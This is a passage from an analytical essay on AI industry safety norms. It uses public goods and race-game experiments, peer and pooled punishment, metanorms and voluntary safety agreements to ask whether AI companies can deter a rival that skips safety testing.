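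These first-round figures also come from before the players saw how their partners behaved. Over the 15 rounds, contributions declined even in groups made up entirely of conditional cooperators, as we would expect from Fischbacher and Gächter's work. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest in the draft that disappointment affects people more than pleasant surprise, but their estimates of the two effects were close. A player's next contribution fell by 0.067 tokens when the others contributed one token less than the player expected, and rose by 0.054 when they contributed one token more.

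The draft describes the damage from selfish players as "gradual rather than all-or-nothing", and finds that cooperators outweigh them unless selfish players are in the majority. But these players were not consistently selfish. In groups of three, they contributed 4 to 6 tokens each in the first round, although they had earlier entered zero or almost zero throughout their tables. A company that never tested its models, whatever its rivals did, could have a larger effect.

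### Neighbours and newcomers

A company may pay more attention to its closest competitors than to the industry as a whole. *Does Heterogeneity Spoil the Basket?* (Angelovski, Di Cagno and colleagues, 2018) studied how low contributions spread when people deal only with their neighbours. Eight players formed a ring, and everyone played a separate two-person public goods game with each neighbour, with 9 tokens per game. Each game affected only the earnings of the two people playing it. In some rings, two players received less from each token contributed to their games (0.4 and 0.6, instead of 0.6 and 0.8), which gave them more reason to withhold. The others knew there were two such players but not where they were in the ring.

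Players contributed an average of 3.48 tokens per game in rings without these members and 2.86 in rings with them. The two members contributed 2.22, their direct neighbours 2.77, and players further away 3.38. In games that involved neither of the two, contributions were close to normal for the first eight rounds, but in rounds 9 to 12 they were 16% lower than in the unaffected rings. The effect weakened as it spread. When one neighbour contributed an extra token, a player contributed about 0.3 more in the next round of the game with that neighbour, but less than 0.1 more in the game with their other neighbour.

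In another version, all eight players had the normal returns, but two never learned what their neighbours contributed or how much they themselves earned. These two contributed the most in the ring, 3.01 tokens, while their direct neighbours contributed only 2.58. The overall average was 2.75, slightly lower than in the first version, even though nobody had a special incentive to free-ride. Angelovski and colleagues think that players withheld in the hope that their neighbour would not notice.

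Suspicion alone may also make cautious developers cooperate less. Grund, Harbring and Thommes (2016), in *Group (Re-)formation in Public Good Games*, mixed people who had played together before with people who had not. Groups with exactly one stranger cooperated significantly less than groups in any other arrangement. The established members seem to have taken the newcomer for a "bad apple", and they cooperated less with one another as well. In further experiments, certain kinds of information prevented this mistake. Established AI companies could similarly distrust a new rival before it had broken any norm, and their distrust could weaken the norm among themselves.

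### Two companies in a race

In these games, nobody can win by being faster. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a race for technological supremacy, a race that researchers have also given to language models. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's previous choices, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. Each round also paid a small amount, which depended on both choices:

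| The player's choice | The rival is safe | The rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player who had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players received 50 units each. Winners and tied players could then suffer a setback that destroyed all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair's assigned group.

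Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' general attitudes to risk to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose unsafe development 56% of the time at both levels, and those who took more risks in a separate gambling task were no more likely to choose it. The researchers later added the condition with a maximum risk of 10%, in which players chose unsafe development 64% of the time.

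The rules of the race help explain why a much higher maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race between two safe players, each earns 59 units. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins and faces only one ninth of the maximum risk of a setback, or 10% when the maximum is 90%. The player's expected earnings rise to about 99 units, while the rival's fall to 8.6. The rival can restore the tie by also making one unsafe move, which raises its expected earnings to 54 units.

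Unlike conditional cooperators in a public goods game, players therefore had a strong financial reason to match an unsafe opponent. This experiment cannot show whether any players who did so were protecting their chance of the prize or responding to what they saw as unfair play, and an AI company could have both motives.

Fernández Domingos and Han did find signs of matching, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. Their main regression covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, starting from the second round. For players who had just made a safe move themselves, the coefficient for an opponent's unsafe move in the previous round was 0.64 in one version and 0.61 in another. A coefficient of 0.64 means that the odds of an unsafe choice are e^0.64, or 1.9, times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one. A player who would be unsafe half the time after a safe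 move would be unsafe about 65% of the time after an unsafe move.

The size of this effect depends on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran the type of regression they had preregistered, which allows each pair to have its own general level of unsafe play. The coefficient was only 0.28, which multiplies the odds by 1.3, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some pairs may have played less safely than others throughout. Players in those pairs could still have influenced each other, but this result is weaker evidence that they responded to the opponent's latest move.

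The evidence that players took more risks when they fell behind is weaker still, even though the paper's title emphasises it. When both players had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind in one version of the main regression (p = 0.048). In the version that left out the player's first-round choice, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe, those ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these estimates isolates cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything earlier in the race.

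### From one rival to a whole industry

In a two-player game, a player whose opponent makes an unsafe move has no safe competitors left, but if one of five AI companies stops testing, each of the others still has three competitors that test. A strong response to a single opponent therefore cannot by itself show that one company could weaken safety norms across an industry.

How the other companies respond depends on whom they compare themselves with. Suppose all five companies test their models for three months, and then one stops testing. A company that matches the average of the other four will cut its testing to 2.25 months. One that follows the majority will change nothing, and one that matches its fastest rival will stop testing altogether. The race experiment cannot distinguish these cases because each player had only one rival. The tables that Fischbacher and colleagues used cannot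 distinguish them either, because participants stated only how they would respond to the others' average contribution. An average of 15 tokens could mean that all three of the others contributed 15, or that two contributed 20 and one contributed 5.

A company in a winner-takes-all race has good reason to watch its fastest rival. One that cares mainly about fairness may be content if most of the industry follows safety norms. The experiments with larger groups fit the fairness explanation better, since a few free-riders lowered contributions without making them collapse, but the players in those experiments weren't competing in a race.

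Retaliation also works differently in a pair than in a larger group. A player who responds to an opponent's unsafe move with an unsafe move affects only that opponent, and can return to safety when the opponent does. In an industry of five, a company that cuts its testing in response to a refuser also affects the three that are still testing. They may then cut their own testing in response to that company, even if they would have ignored the refuser. One refuser is a smaller share of a larger group, but it can also set off reactions that can't happen between two players.

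### Where matching stops

If companies match the average exactly, one company that never tests is enough to drive the others' testing time towards zero. Suppose that a fifth company never tests and the other four always copy the average of their competitors. Their testing time falls by a quarter at each step, from 3 months to 2.25, then 1.7, then 1.3, and so on.

The decline stops earlier if each company does some testing regardless of its rivals. For example, suppose each of five companies tests for 1.5 months, plus half the average of its competitors' testing times. When all five follow this rule, each tests for three months. If one stops testing, the other four settle at 2.4 months. If each company instead tests for only 0.3 months, plus nine tenths of its competitors' average, all five still start at three months, but the other four fall to less than one month when one stops.

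In Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, players who expected the others to contribute nothing gave, on average, only about 1 of their 20 tokens. AI companies probably have more reason to be careful even when others aren't, because testing also protects them from lawsuits, lost customers and product failures. However, some companies' safety policies allow them to relax certain safeguards if a rival does without them.

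A few unconditional contributors can also stop the decline. If one of the five companies always tests for three months, one never tests, and the other three match the average exactly, those three settle at 1.5 months. If a second company always tests for three months and only two match the average, those two settle at 2 months. Unconditional contributors seem to be a minority among experimental participants. De Oliveira and colleagues cite two studies in their 2009 draft in which they made up 13% and 18% of participants. In the 2001 Zurich experiment, nobody kept contributing a substantial amount regardless of what the others did.

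A decline caused by matching may also be reversible. Fischbacher and Gächter point to a 1988 experiment in which James Andreoni restarted a public goods game after contributions had fallen. Players began to cooperate again, so contributions had evidently not fallen just because players learned that they earned more by withholding.

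## How strong punishment must be to deter a refuser

In the games described so far, a player who resents a free-rider can respond only by contributing less, which also hurts the players who still contribute. Many real groups can penalize the free-rider directly. Economists use the term "peer punishment" for giving up some of one's own earnings to reduce another player's. If four AI companies could impose a large enough loss on a fifth that skips safety testing, the fifth would no longer profit from skipping it, and the other four would have less reason to skip it too.

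### The basic experiment

Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to each round of their four-player game. After seeing what each of the others had contributed, players could assign each of them up to ten penalties. Each penalty took away 10% of the target's earnings from that round. Assigning a target one penalty cost the punisher 1 point, three cost 4 points, and ten cost 30. If three full contributors each assign one penalty to a lone refuser, they pay 1 point each and the refuser loses 13.2 of its 44 points, more than the 12 it gained by refusing.

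Some groups stayed together for all ten rounds. In other sessions the experimenters formed new groups every round, so a punisher was unlikely to meet the same free-rider again and had almost nothing to gain from changing anyone's behavior. The 112 students still punished free-riders, and they contributed far more when punishment was possible.

| Average contribution (out of 20) | Without punishment | With punishment |
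|---|---|---|
| New groups each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The heaviest penalties went to players who contributed far less than the rest of their group. In the fixed groups, players who contributed at least 14 points less than the others' average received 6.8 penalties on average, which took away about two thirds of their earnings for the round. A lone refuser has to lose only 27% of its earnings to be no better off than if it had contributed, so their groups punished them well beyond the break-even point.

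It is less clear why punishment worked. In their review *Punishment*, Raihani and Bshary call it premature to conclude that punishment makes its targets more cooperative, because a player who contributes more after a penalty may just be matching the others' higher contributions. Fehr and Gächter also saw contributions jump as soon as they introduced punishment, before anyone had used it, perhaps partly because conditional cooperators now expected more from the others. A company determined to ignore what its rivals do would not respond to such expectations, and would comply only if the penalty outweighed what it gained by refusing.

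### How much harm each point must do

In *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, Nikiforakis and Normann (2005) varied only the strength of punishment. Their 120 participants played Fehr and Gächter's game in fixed groups for ten rounds. Each point a punisher spent removed one, two, three or four points from the target, depending on the group.

| Points removed per point spent | Average contribution | Average contribution, rounds 6–10 | Average earnings per round |
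|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.7 | 1.9 | 22.8 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 23.9 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 17.4 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 17.9 | 28.1 |

Contributions fell over time when each punishment point took only one unit from its target's earnings, stayed roughly level when it took two, and rose when it took three or four. Only the two strongest versions left groups significantly richer than groups without punishment, because weaker punishment used up most of what the extra cooperation produced. Players also punished less when punishment was stronger, buying 230 points in the first five rounds when each took one unit and 70 when each took four.

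The threshold of three is not sharp. There were only six groups for each strength, and they differed widely. Where a point removed just one, two groups still contributed more than 14 on average, while three contributed less than 4. But other experiments fit the general pattern. Nikiforakis and Normann report that Fehr and Gächter again found much more cooperation in a 2002 experiment with a ratio of three, and that another team found no significant effect with a ratio of one. Egas and Riedl varied both the cost and the impact of punishment in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation* (2008). Engelmann and Nikiforakis list that paper among the experiments where groups often earned less when they could punish.

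How strong punishment must be also depends on how tempting it is to refuse. *If Cooperation is Likely Punish Mildly* (Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2013) tested this with a game played in groups of five. Refusing while the other four cooperated gained a player 0.8 points in an easy version and 3.2 in a hard one. Cooperators could give up 1 point to fine every refuser in the group. In the easy version, a fine of 2 worked as well as a fine of 4 and left the group better off. In the hard version, a fine of 2 was less than the gain from refusing. It raised cooperation a little but left players with fewer points than if there had been no fines, and only the fine of 4 made a large difference.

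### Short and long horizons

Punishment lowers earnings at first, while free-riders are still learning to expect it. Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested whether it raises earnings later by telling some groups of three that they would play ten rounds and others fifty. Each point spent on punishment took three from the player punished. Yong (2008) reports in *Why punishment is worth it in the end* that punishment raised contributions by 3.6 tokens in the short game and 9.6 in the long one. It reduced earnings by 4.7 tokens per round in the short game but increased them by about 3 in the long one.

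Players in the long game contributed more and punished less from the start. "Punishment just works as a threat," Gächter told Bryner in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*. Publicity can make a threat more effective. In the simulations in *Making an Example* (Cimpeanu and Han, 2020), punishers who gave up some of their payoff to advertise their punishments could sustain cooperation even when punishment itself was inefficient, provided that some would-be refusers noticed and feared punishment.

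In the fiftieth round, earnings fell sharply as players took a last chance to free-ride or punished without fear of the consequences. AI companies that expect to sell products for decades are somewhat like players in the long game, while those that expect one company to win a decisive prize within two or three years are closer to players in the final rounds, when the threat of punishment is weakest.

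The long-run gains in these experiments also depend on players receiving 20 new tokens each round, however much they lost in the round before. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) point out that punishment outside the lab can do lasting damage. If a hunter fights a lazy companion, both are weaker the next day and catch less, and these losses can build up until they cancel the benefits of cooperation.

### How a growing minority exhausts the punishers

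The amount each contributor must spend on deterrence rises steeply with the number of refusers. In the four-player game, if each point spent on punishment removes three, the contributors must spend 4 points between them to cancel one refuser's gain of 12. The table shows how much each contributor would have to spend to do this to every refuser.

| Refusers | Contributors | Each contributor's earnings before punishing | Cost to each contributor |
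|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 24 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 12 |

Each additional refuser adds a player to punish, removes one who could help punish, and leaves the remaining contributors with fewer points. With three refusers, the last contributor would need 12 points to punish them enough and has only 8. Even if punishment were stronger, with each point spent removing four from a refuser, the contributor would still need 9.

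Punishing early can leave the punishers better off. If a penalty persuades a lone refuser to contribute from then on, each of the other three gives up 1.33 points once and earns 8 more in every later round. Roberts (2013) argues in *When Punishment Pays* that much of the experimental evidence for punishment comes from repeated games in which punishers could expect this kind of net benefit. Each contributor would still prefer to leave the punishing to the other two, a problem known as second-order free-riding.

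With the same numbers, a few people can hold a much larger group to a norm. Suppose one of the four players is willing to punish and the other three care only about money. If everyone is contributing and one player stops, the punisher can cancel that player's gain by giving up 4 of their own 24 points. This threat is enough to deter each of the three selfish players separately, and it fails only if they all stop at once. Fehr and Fischbacher write in *The nature of human altruism* (2003) that, depending on the environment, a minority of altruists can force a selfish majority to cooperate, or a few egoists can lead many altruists to defect.

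### Punishing one refuser at a time

If there are too many refusers to punish at once, contributors can concentrate on one at a time. The lone contributor with 8 points can spend 4 to cancel the first refuser's gain. If that refuser starts contributing, the two contributors will have 16 points each and can deter the next refuser by spending 2 each. Three contributors can then deter the last refuser by spending 1.33 each.

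Johnson (2015), in *Escaping the Tragedy of the Commons through Targeted Punishment*, studied this idea in simulations of 200 players, each slightly more inclined to refuse than the one before. A refuser whom the punishers hold to be at fault suffers a loss of

π × (number of punishers) / (number of refusers at fault),

where π is the strength of each punisher. When all the players began by cooperating, cooperation survived at almost every setting. When they all began by refusing and cooperators punished every refuser equally, it took much stronger punishment to establish cooperation, because the few early cooperators spread their efforts too thinly.

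Johnson then changed the rule so that a refuser was at fault only if the player just before it in the order was cooperating. Once one player gave in, the next would be at fault for refusing, so cooperation spread down the order with much weaker punishment. In a second version, players formed groups of ten, and a refuser was at fault only once 80% of the previous group cooperated. This version worked in even more settings. In about 12% of the settings Johnson examined, cooperation could survive but the player-by-player rule could not establish it. With the group rule, the figure was just over 3%.

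These strategies require punishers to know who is most willing to cooperate and to agree on whom to punish next. Approximate knowledge may be enough, because the strategies still worked over a wide range of settings when Johnson moved a quarter of the players to random places in the order. Johnson leaves retaliation out of the model because it covers cases where everyone recognises the benefits of cooperating, but AI developers disagree about those benefits.

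Targeting also does not make the final refuser easier to deter. In Johnson's model, the most reluctant player eventually faces 199 punishers, so almost any strength of punishment is enough. In an industry of five companies, the last refuser would face only four. If those four together could not make refusal unprofitable, the order in which they had persuaded one another would not matter.

### When punishment backfires

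Free-riders in these experiments can also punish contributors. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the four-player game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each token spent on punishment took three from the punished player. Players often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more in some cities, such as Muscat and Athens, but rarely in others, such as Boston and Melbourne. Some groups of participants punished generous players as harshly as free-riders.

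Average contributions with punishment ranged from 29% to 90% of the endowment across the 16 cities. Low contributors gave significantly more after a penalty in only 11 cities, and penalties were less effective against free-riders in cities where players punished contributors more often (a correlation of −0.87). Revenge seems to partly explain why players punished contributors, because those who had received penalties in one round were more likely to do so in the next. Punishing contributors was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

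These players had to guess whom to take revenge on, because the experimenters never revealed who had punished whom. Nikiforakis and Normann report that when Nikiforakis added a stage in which players could strike back, cooperation fell significantly and groups earned less than they did with no punishment at all. An AI company that loses a contract or a supplier will usually know which rival was responsible, so the experiments with anonymous punishers probably make deterrence look easier than it would be in the industry.

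Fear of retaliation can protect the worst offenders most. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, observed encounters between strangers outside the laboratory. Unlike Fehr and Gächter's players, people did not punish serious violations more than mild ones, either by confronting the violator or by withholding help. But they worried more about the violator's reaction when the violation was serious.

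Companies may also punish for the wrong reason, since accusing a competitor of carelessness can win over its customers. In one experiment in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, 950 people played a game in which one player could keep $20 or share it with another, and in some versions a third player received a bonus for imposing a fine. Paying the third player to punish undermined cooperation. An accusation from a company with nothing to gain should therefore be more effective than one from the refuser's closest competitor.

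### Slowing a rival in a race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled punishment as a loss of speed in the race where unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. A punisher always works safely. After a rival makes an unsafe move, the punisher slows that rival down but also loses some speed itself. Companies might punish a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate with it.

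In the public goods game, punishment achieves little if it hurts the punisher as much as the target. In this race, such punishment can be very effective, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one will lose the prize anyway. If punishment stops both developers completely, the punisher gives up almost nothing, while the refuser loses a prize it would otherwise have won. A refuser then does well only against other refusers.

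This changes the previous calculation of the critical minority. Two punishers who meet still earn 1/2 each, and two refusers still earn q/2 each, where q is again (1 − p) × s. But a punisher and a refuser who meet now earn nothing. Refusers therefore earn more on average than punishers only if their share exceeds 1 / (1 + q).

| Setback risk p (with s = 1.5) | Share of refusers needed without punishment | Share needed if all safe developers punish |
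|---|---|---|
| 50% | A single one | 57% |
| 70% | 18% | 69% |
| 80% | 57% | 77% |

Han and colleagues do not give these shares, but their results agree with them. They find that punishers do better than refusers in an evenly split population whenever the setback risk is above 33%, instead of the 78% needed without punishment. Milder punishment lowers this threshold less. If it slows both developers by 0.75, the refuser still wins but takes about twice as long, and the threshold calculated from the paper's payoffs falls only to about 67%.

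The result depends on developers racing in pairs. In a race among five companies, a punisher that stopped both itself and the refuser would leave the prize to the other three. Even in pairs, the protection may not last. Once refusers have disappeared, safe developers who never punish do just as well as punishers and can replace them by chance. Refusers can then return.

Punishment that slows a refuser a lot and the punisher only a little has a different drawback, which is that it can enforce a norm whether or not the norm is worth having. Such a punisher wins the race, so punishers take over even in the innovation zone, where unsafe work earns developers more as a group. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

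Han and colleagues therefore also tested rewards, with safe developers giving up some speed to help other safe developers go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Rewards improve on ordinary safe behaviour only if they add more speed than the giver loses. Developers who give rewards remain rare because others accept the help without returning it, but these givers make it easier for safe developers in general to displace refusers. At intermediate risks, punishment usually reduced unsafe work at least as much as rewards did. Rewards did better when the giver's loss and the recipient's gain were both large, such as when a developer gave up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to another's. They also caused no over-regulation at low risks. The researchers conclude that rewards are the safer choice while nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that punishment may be better once the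 risk is clearly high.

### What a company can do to a rival

An AI company can punish a competitor by publicising its poor test results in the hope that customers leave, hiring its engineers, refusing to sell to it, or shutting it out of joint research. These measures do less harm when the competitor has good alternatives, so the company can't guarantee that each dollar it spends will take three dollars from the competitor. Suppose a supplier of computing power gives up $1 billion in profit by cutting off a refuser. If the refuser has no other supplier and loses $3 billion, the supplier has matched the ratio of three that worked in the laboratory. If the refuser can rent the same capacity elsewhere for an extra $100 million, the ratio is 0.1.

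A developer that owns its data centres or designs its own chips is hard to punish through suppliers. Shutting a company out of joint research has little effect if the others publish their results, and withholding safety research might make the refuser's models more dangerous. Competition law may also forbid rivals from agreeing on a boycott.

Size helps protect a refuser. A company with more customers may gain more by releasing its models early, so its rivals have to impose a larger penalty to deter it. It can also do more damage if it retaliates. State backing can be an even better defence, because a government can make up a company's losses. In the four-player example, if somebody refunded half of every fine, each contributor would have to give up 2.67 points instead of 1.33 to deter one refuser, and if they refunded all of it, no fine would be large enough.

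A refuser who cannot be punished does not necessarily end the norm among the others. Suppose that one of the four players is immune to punishment and never contributes. If one of the other three is tempted to stop contributing too, the remaining two can cancel its gain by spending 2 points each on punishment, and they have more than enough points to do so. Punishment can therefore sustain a norm among the companies it reaches, as long as they are willing to punish one another while the refuser goes unpunished.

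## Who pays for punishment

Punishing a refuser helps every company that keeps the norm, but only the companies that punish bear the burden. Suppose two of the three contributors in the four-player game each spend 2 of the 4 points needed to cancel a lone refuser's gain. They finish the round with 22 points each. The third contributor finishes with 24 and is a second-order free-rider, because it keeps the norm but leaves the punishing to others.

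If players copy whoever earns most, punishers gradually turn into contributors who don't punish. This can go unnoticed for a long time, because punishers and non-punishers both earn 32 points while everyone contributes. But the fewer punishers are left, the more points each must give up when a refuser appears. Once nobody is willing to punish, the next refuser keeps its gain of 12 points and others start to copy it.

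Punishers may survive if each gains more from the compliance they enforce than they lose by enforcing it. Even then, they cannot become more than a modest share of the population, as Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out. Researchers have proposed ways to make punishment last, but each depends on conditions that an industry may not meet.

### Punishing those who do not punish

One idea is to punish second-order free-riders too. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this a metanorm and tested it in a simulation in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). The model has 20 agents with two traits, boldness and vengefulness. It gives each agent in turn a probability of being seen by the others, and the agent breaks the norm if its boldness is greater than that probability. Breaking the norm gains the agent 3 points and takes 1 from each of the others. An agent that sees the violation may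 give up 2 points to take 9 from the violator, and its vengefulness is the probability that it does so. After every four rounds, the model makes extra copies of the highest-scoring agents and drops the lowest-scoring ones.

In this version, vengeful agents lose points by punishing violators, but everyone benefits from the punishment, so vengefulness declines, boldness rises and the norm collapses. Axelrod then let agents punish anyone they saw ignoring a violation, again giving up 2 points to take away 9. The norm held in all five runs of 100 generations each.

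Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. The collapse starts when agents comply almost perfectly. They then break the norm only when they are very unlikely to be seen, and in the model, an agent who ignores such a violation is just as unlikely to be seen ignoring it. Forgiving agents therefore escape punishment, while vengeful ones still lose points when they punish the few violations they notice. Vengefulness can also decline by chance during periods without violations, because it affects no one's score until somebody breaks the norm.

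Galan and Izquierdo found that a greater temptation to break the norm could protect it. When they raised the reward for a violation from 3 points to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs, because agents broke it often enough to expose those who did not punish. In Axelrod's version, an agent could gain at most 3 points per round by breaking the norm but could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo thought it more realistic for people to treat a bystander less harshly than an offender. When they made the metanorm milder by dividing both the cost and the impact of punishing non-punishers by ten, the norm collapsed quickly.

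The metanorm also assumes that each agent is as willing to punish bystanders as violators. Without this link, Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to last, because agents who kept it but left enforcement to others would do better. Among AI companies, a metanorm might mean penalising a cloud provider that keeps renting computers to a refuser. A company might be willing to criticise the refuser but not to quarrel with its own supplier.

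Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed mathematically in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992) that a strict metanorm can be stable. They modeled "moralistic" players, who cooperate, punish anyone who does not cooperate, and punish anyone who fails to punish. If nearly everyone is moralistic and punishment is harsh enough, a player who fails to do any of these things does worse than the rest.

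However, the argument doesn't depend on cooperation benefiting the group. Moralistic players can enforce any behaviour, even one that harms everybody, as *Punishment* also emphasises. Suppose four out of five AI companies punished any company that delayed a launch for safety testing, and any company that didn't join in the punishing. The fifth would have to stop testing, just as a careless company would have to start if the other four enforced testing. Strong enforcement can therefore protect an industry's norm against a single holdout, but it doesn't ensure that the norm is safe.

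### Punishing only when others will join in

A company may be willing to help punish another but afraid to do it alone. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models punishers who first find out how many others are willing to join them. Players meet in groups of 18, and those prepared to punish give up some of their payoff to signal it. If enough of them signal, they cooperate and punish anyone who doesn't cooperate. Otherwise they do neither, and lose only what they gave up to signal. A group lasts for 25 rounds on average, and players who have been punished cooperate from then on to avoid further punishment.

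Another assumption in the model is that the total cost of punishing a free-rider falls as more punishers take part, partly because a heavily outnumbered target is unlikely to fight back. A lone punisher would bear 1.5 times the cost of cooperating. With four punishers, each would bear about 0.09 times the cost of cooperating, for a total of 0.375 times.

Second-order free-riding does not eliminate these punishers. In a group with exactly as many punishers as it needs, any punisher who stopped would end the group's cooperation and lose its benefits. Punishers do worse than others in groups with more than enough punishers, where some could safely stop, and in groups with too few, where signalling lowers their payoff and achieves nothing. The population settles on a mixture in which these gains and losses balance. When the researchers added players who never punished but cooperated if enough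 others signalled, these players replaced the ordinary non-punishers, while the share of punishers stayed about the same. Groups can also benefit without everyone punishing. With four punishers required in each group of 18, groups achieved about two thirds of the gains possible with higher requirements.

Punishment is harder to start, because a population without any punishers is also stable. The first few punishers rarely find enough partners, so what they give up to signal is usually wasted. Punishers can spread from small numbers if they meet one another slightly more often than by chance, but in the main examples this worked when cooperation produced four times what cooperators gave up, and not when it produced twice as much. Signaling must also require a substantial sacrifice. Otherwise, players could signal to set off punishment and then leave others to carry it out.

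AI companies could do something similar by signing contracts to stop supplying a refuser once a certain number of other suppliers had signed. A signed contract would be more credible than a press release. Acting together would also make each company's sacrifice more effective, because the refuser could not simply switch to another supplier. It might not reduce the cost to each company, because each would still lose its own sales to the refuser.

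### Paying an enforcer in advance

Societies usually hand punishment over to an institution, such as a police force, and pay for it through taxes. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares this pooled punishment with peer punishment in an evolutionary model. Peer punishers pay only after somebody breaks the norm, whereas members of a pool pay every round, even if nobody breaks it.

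This gives cooperators more reason to free-ride on punishment, because those who don't fund the pool save the fee in every round. The pool soon runs out of money unless it also fines them. These second-order free-riders are easy to identify, since the pool's accounts show who hasn't paid even when everyone is cooperating. Under a metanorm, nobody can tell who would fail to punish until somebody breaks the norm. An institution that fines non-payers can therefore survive the long periods without violations that gradually undermined Axelrod's metanorm.

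*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested the model with people. In groups of five, each player could contribute €0.50 to a common project, which multiplied the money by 3.1 and divided it among those taking part. Players could instead stay out and receive a fixed €0.40. Before seeing what the others had contributed, they could pay €0.50 for a "police" that fined each free-rider €1 for every player who had paid. In eight of the groups, players could also punish one another directly afterwards, paying €0.50 for each €1 fine.

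In the first ten rounds, only free-riders could be fined. In the last fifteen, contributors who did not support punishment faced the same fines. In groups that had only the police, few players paid for them before this change and most did afterward. In groups with both kinds of punishment, direct punishment fell almost to zero, and a majority of players paid for the police 87.5% of the time during the last ten rounds. Free-riding also fell.

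Stability was expensive. If everyone contributed and nobody paid for the police, each player would earn €1.05 per round. If everyone also paid for the police, each would earn €0.55, not much more than a player who stayed out. Yet when all five were paying, anyone who stopped alone would save €0.50 and face €4 in fines, so no player could gain by stopping. Traulsen and colleagues had deliberately made the police inefficient to test whether players would choose stability or profit. A real inspectorate could cost its members far less relative to what they gain.

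In very large populations, punishment pools seldom form, even if people can opt out of the common project. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, found that a matching fund that rewards cooperation can help start one. The fund works best if it also rewards payments to the pool, and it disappears as pooled punishment takes over.

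A group can also let one person do the punishing. O'Gorman, Henrich and van Vugt, in *Constraining free-riding in public goods games*, had 136 students play a four-player game in groups that changed every round. All the students played six rounds without punishment. For the next six rounds, some students still had no punishment, some played with everyone able to punish, and the rest played in groups where the computer chose one member to be the only punisher. Each point spent on punishment took three points from the target.

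| Compared with players who could not punish | One punisher | Everyone can punish |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | +5.5 | +6.2 |
| Average profit per round | −5.5 | −11.6 |

Contributions did not differ significantly between the two kinds of punishment, so one punisher did about as well as four and wasted much less. Each extra point contributed was worth one extra point to the group, which implies that fees and fines used up roughly 11 points per player per round with one punisher and 18 with four. Over these six rounds, players in both arrangements earned less than players without punishment. O'Gorman and colleagues expected that to change in a longer game, because contributions were stable with punishment and fell by about one point per round without it.

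Punishing was optional, and the players given the power to punish gained little from using it because they were unlikely to meet the same players again. They still punished at 57% of their opportunities, compared with 39% when everyone could punish, perhaps because they could not leave it to someone else. But the experimenters decided who could punish, whereas rival AI companies would have to agree on that themselves.

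### Choosing to live under sanctions

Companies may resist joining an arrangement that can punish them. *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006) describes an experiment, since adapted for language models, on how such reluctance changes with experience. Before each of 30 rounds, 84 participants chose between a community whose members could reward and punish one another and one whose members could not. Only about a third chose the community with sanctions in the first round. By the end, more than 90% were in that community and contributing almost everything they had, while contributions in the other had fallen to almost nothing.

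Punishers initially earned less than cooperators who did not punish, but the gap shrank as free-riding became rare and there was less to punish. Many free-riders contributed generously as soon as they moved, and some also began to punish others. A small group willing to pay for enforcement at the start could therefore attract most of the population, including people who had at first refused.

The free-riders had a good reason to move, because each community had its own common project. Once the contributors left, the free-riders who stayed had nobody to exploit. An AI company that stays outside a safety agreement loses much less. It can sell to the same customers as the companies inside, and if their restraint makes a disaster less likely, it benefits too.

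### Signing a safety agreement

A voluntary agreement might withhold some of these benefits from companies that don't sign. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds such agreements to the short race in which unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Before racing, two developers can promise each other to work safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept it. A developer that breaks its promise risks being slowed down, but one that never made a promise cannot be punished.

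The model includes five strategies:

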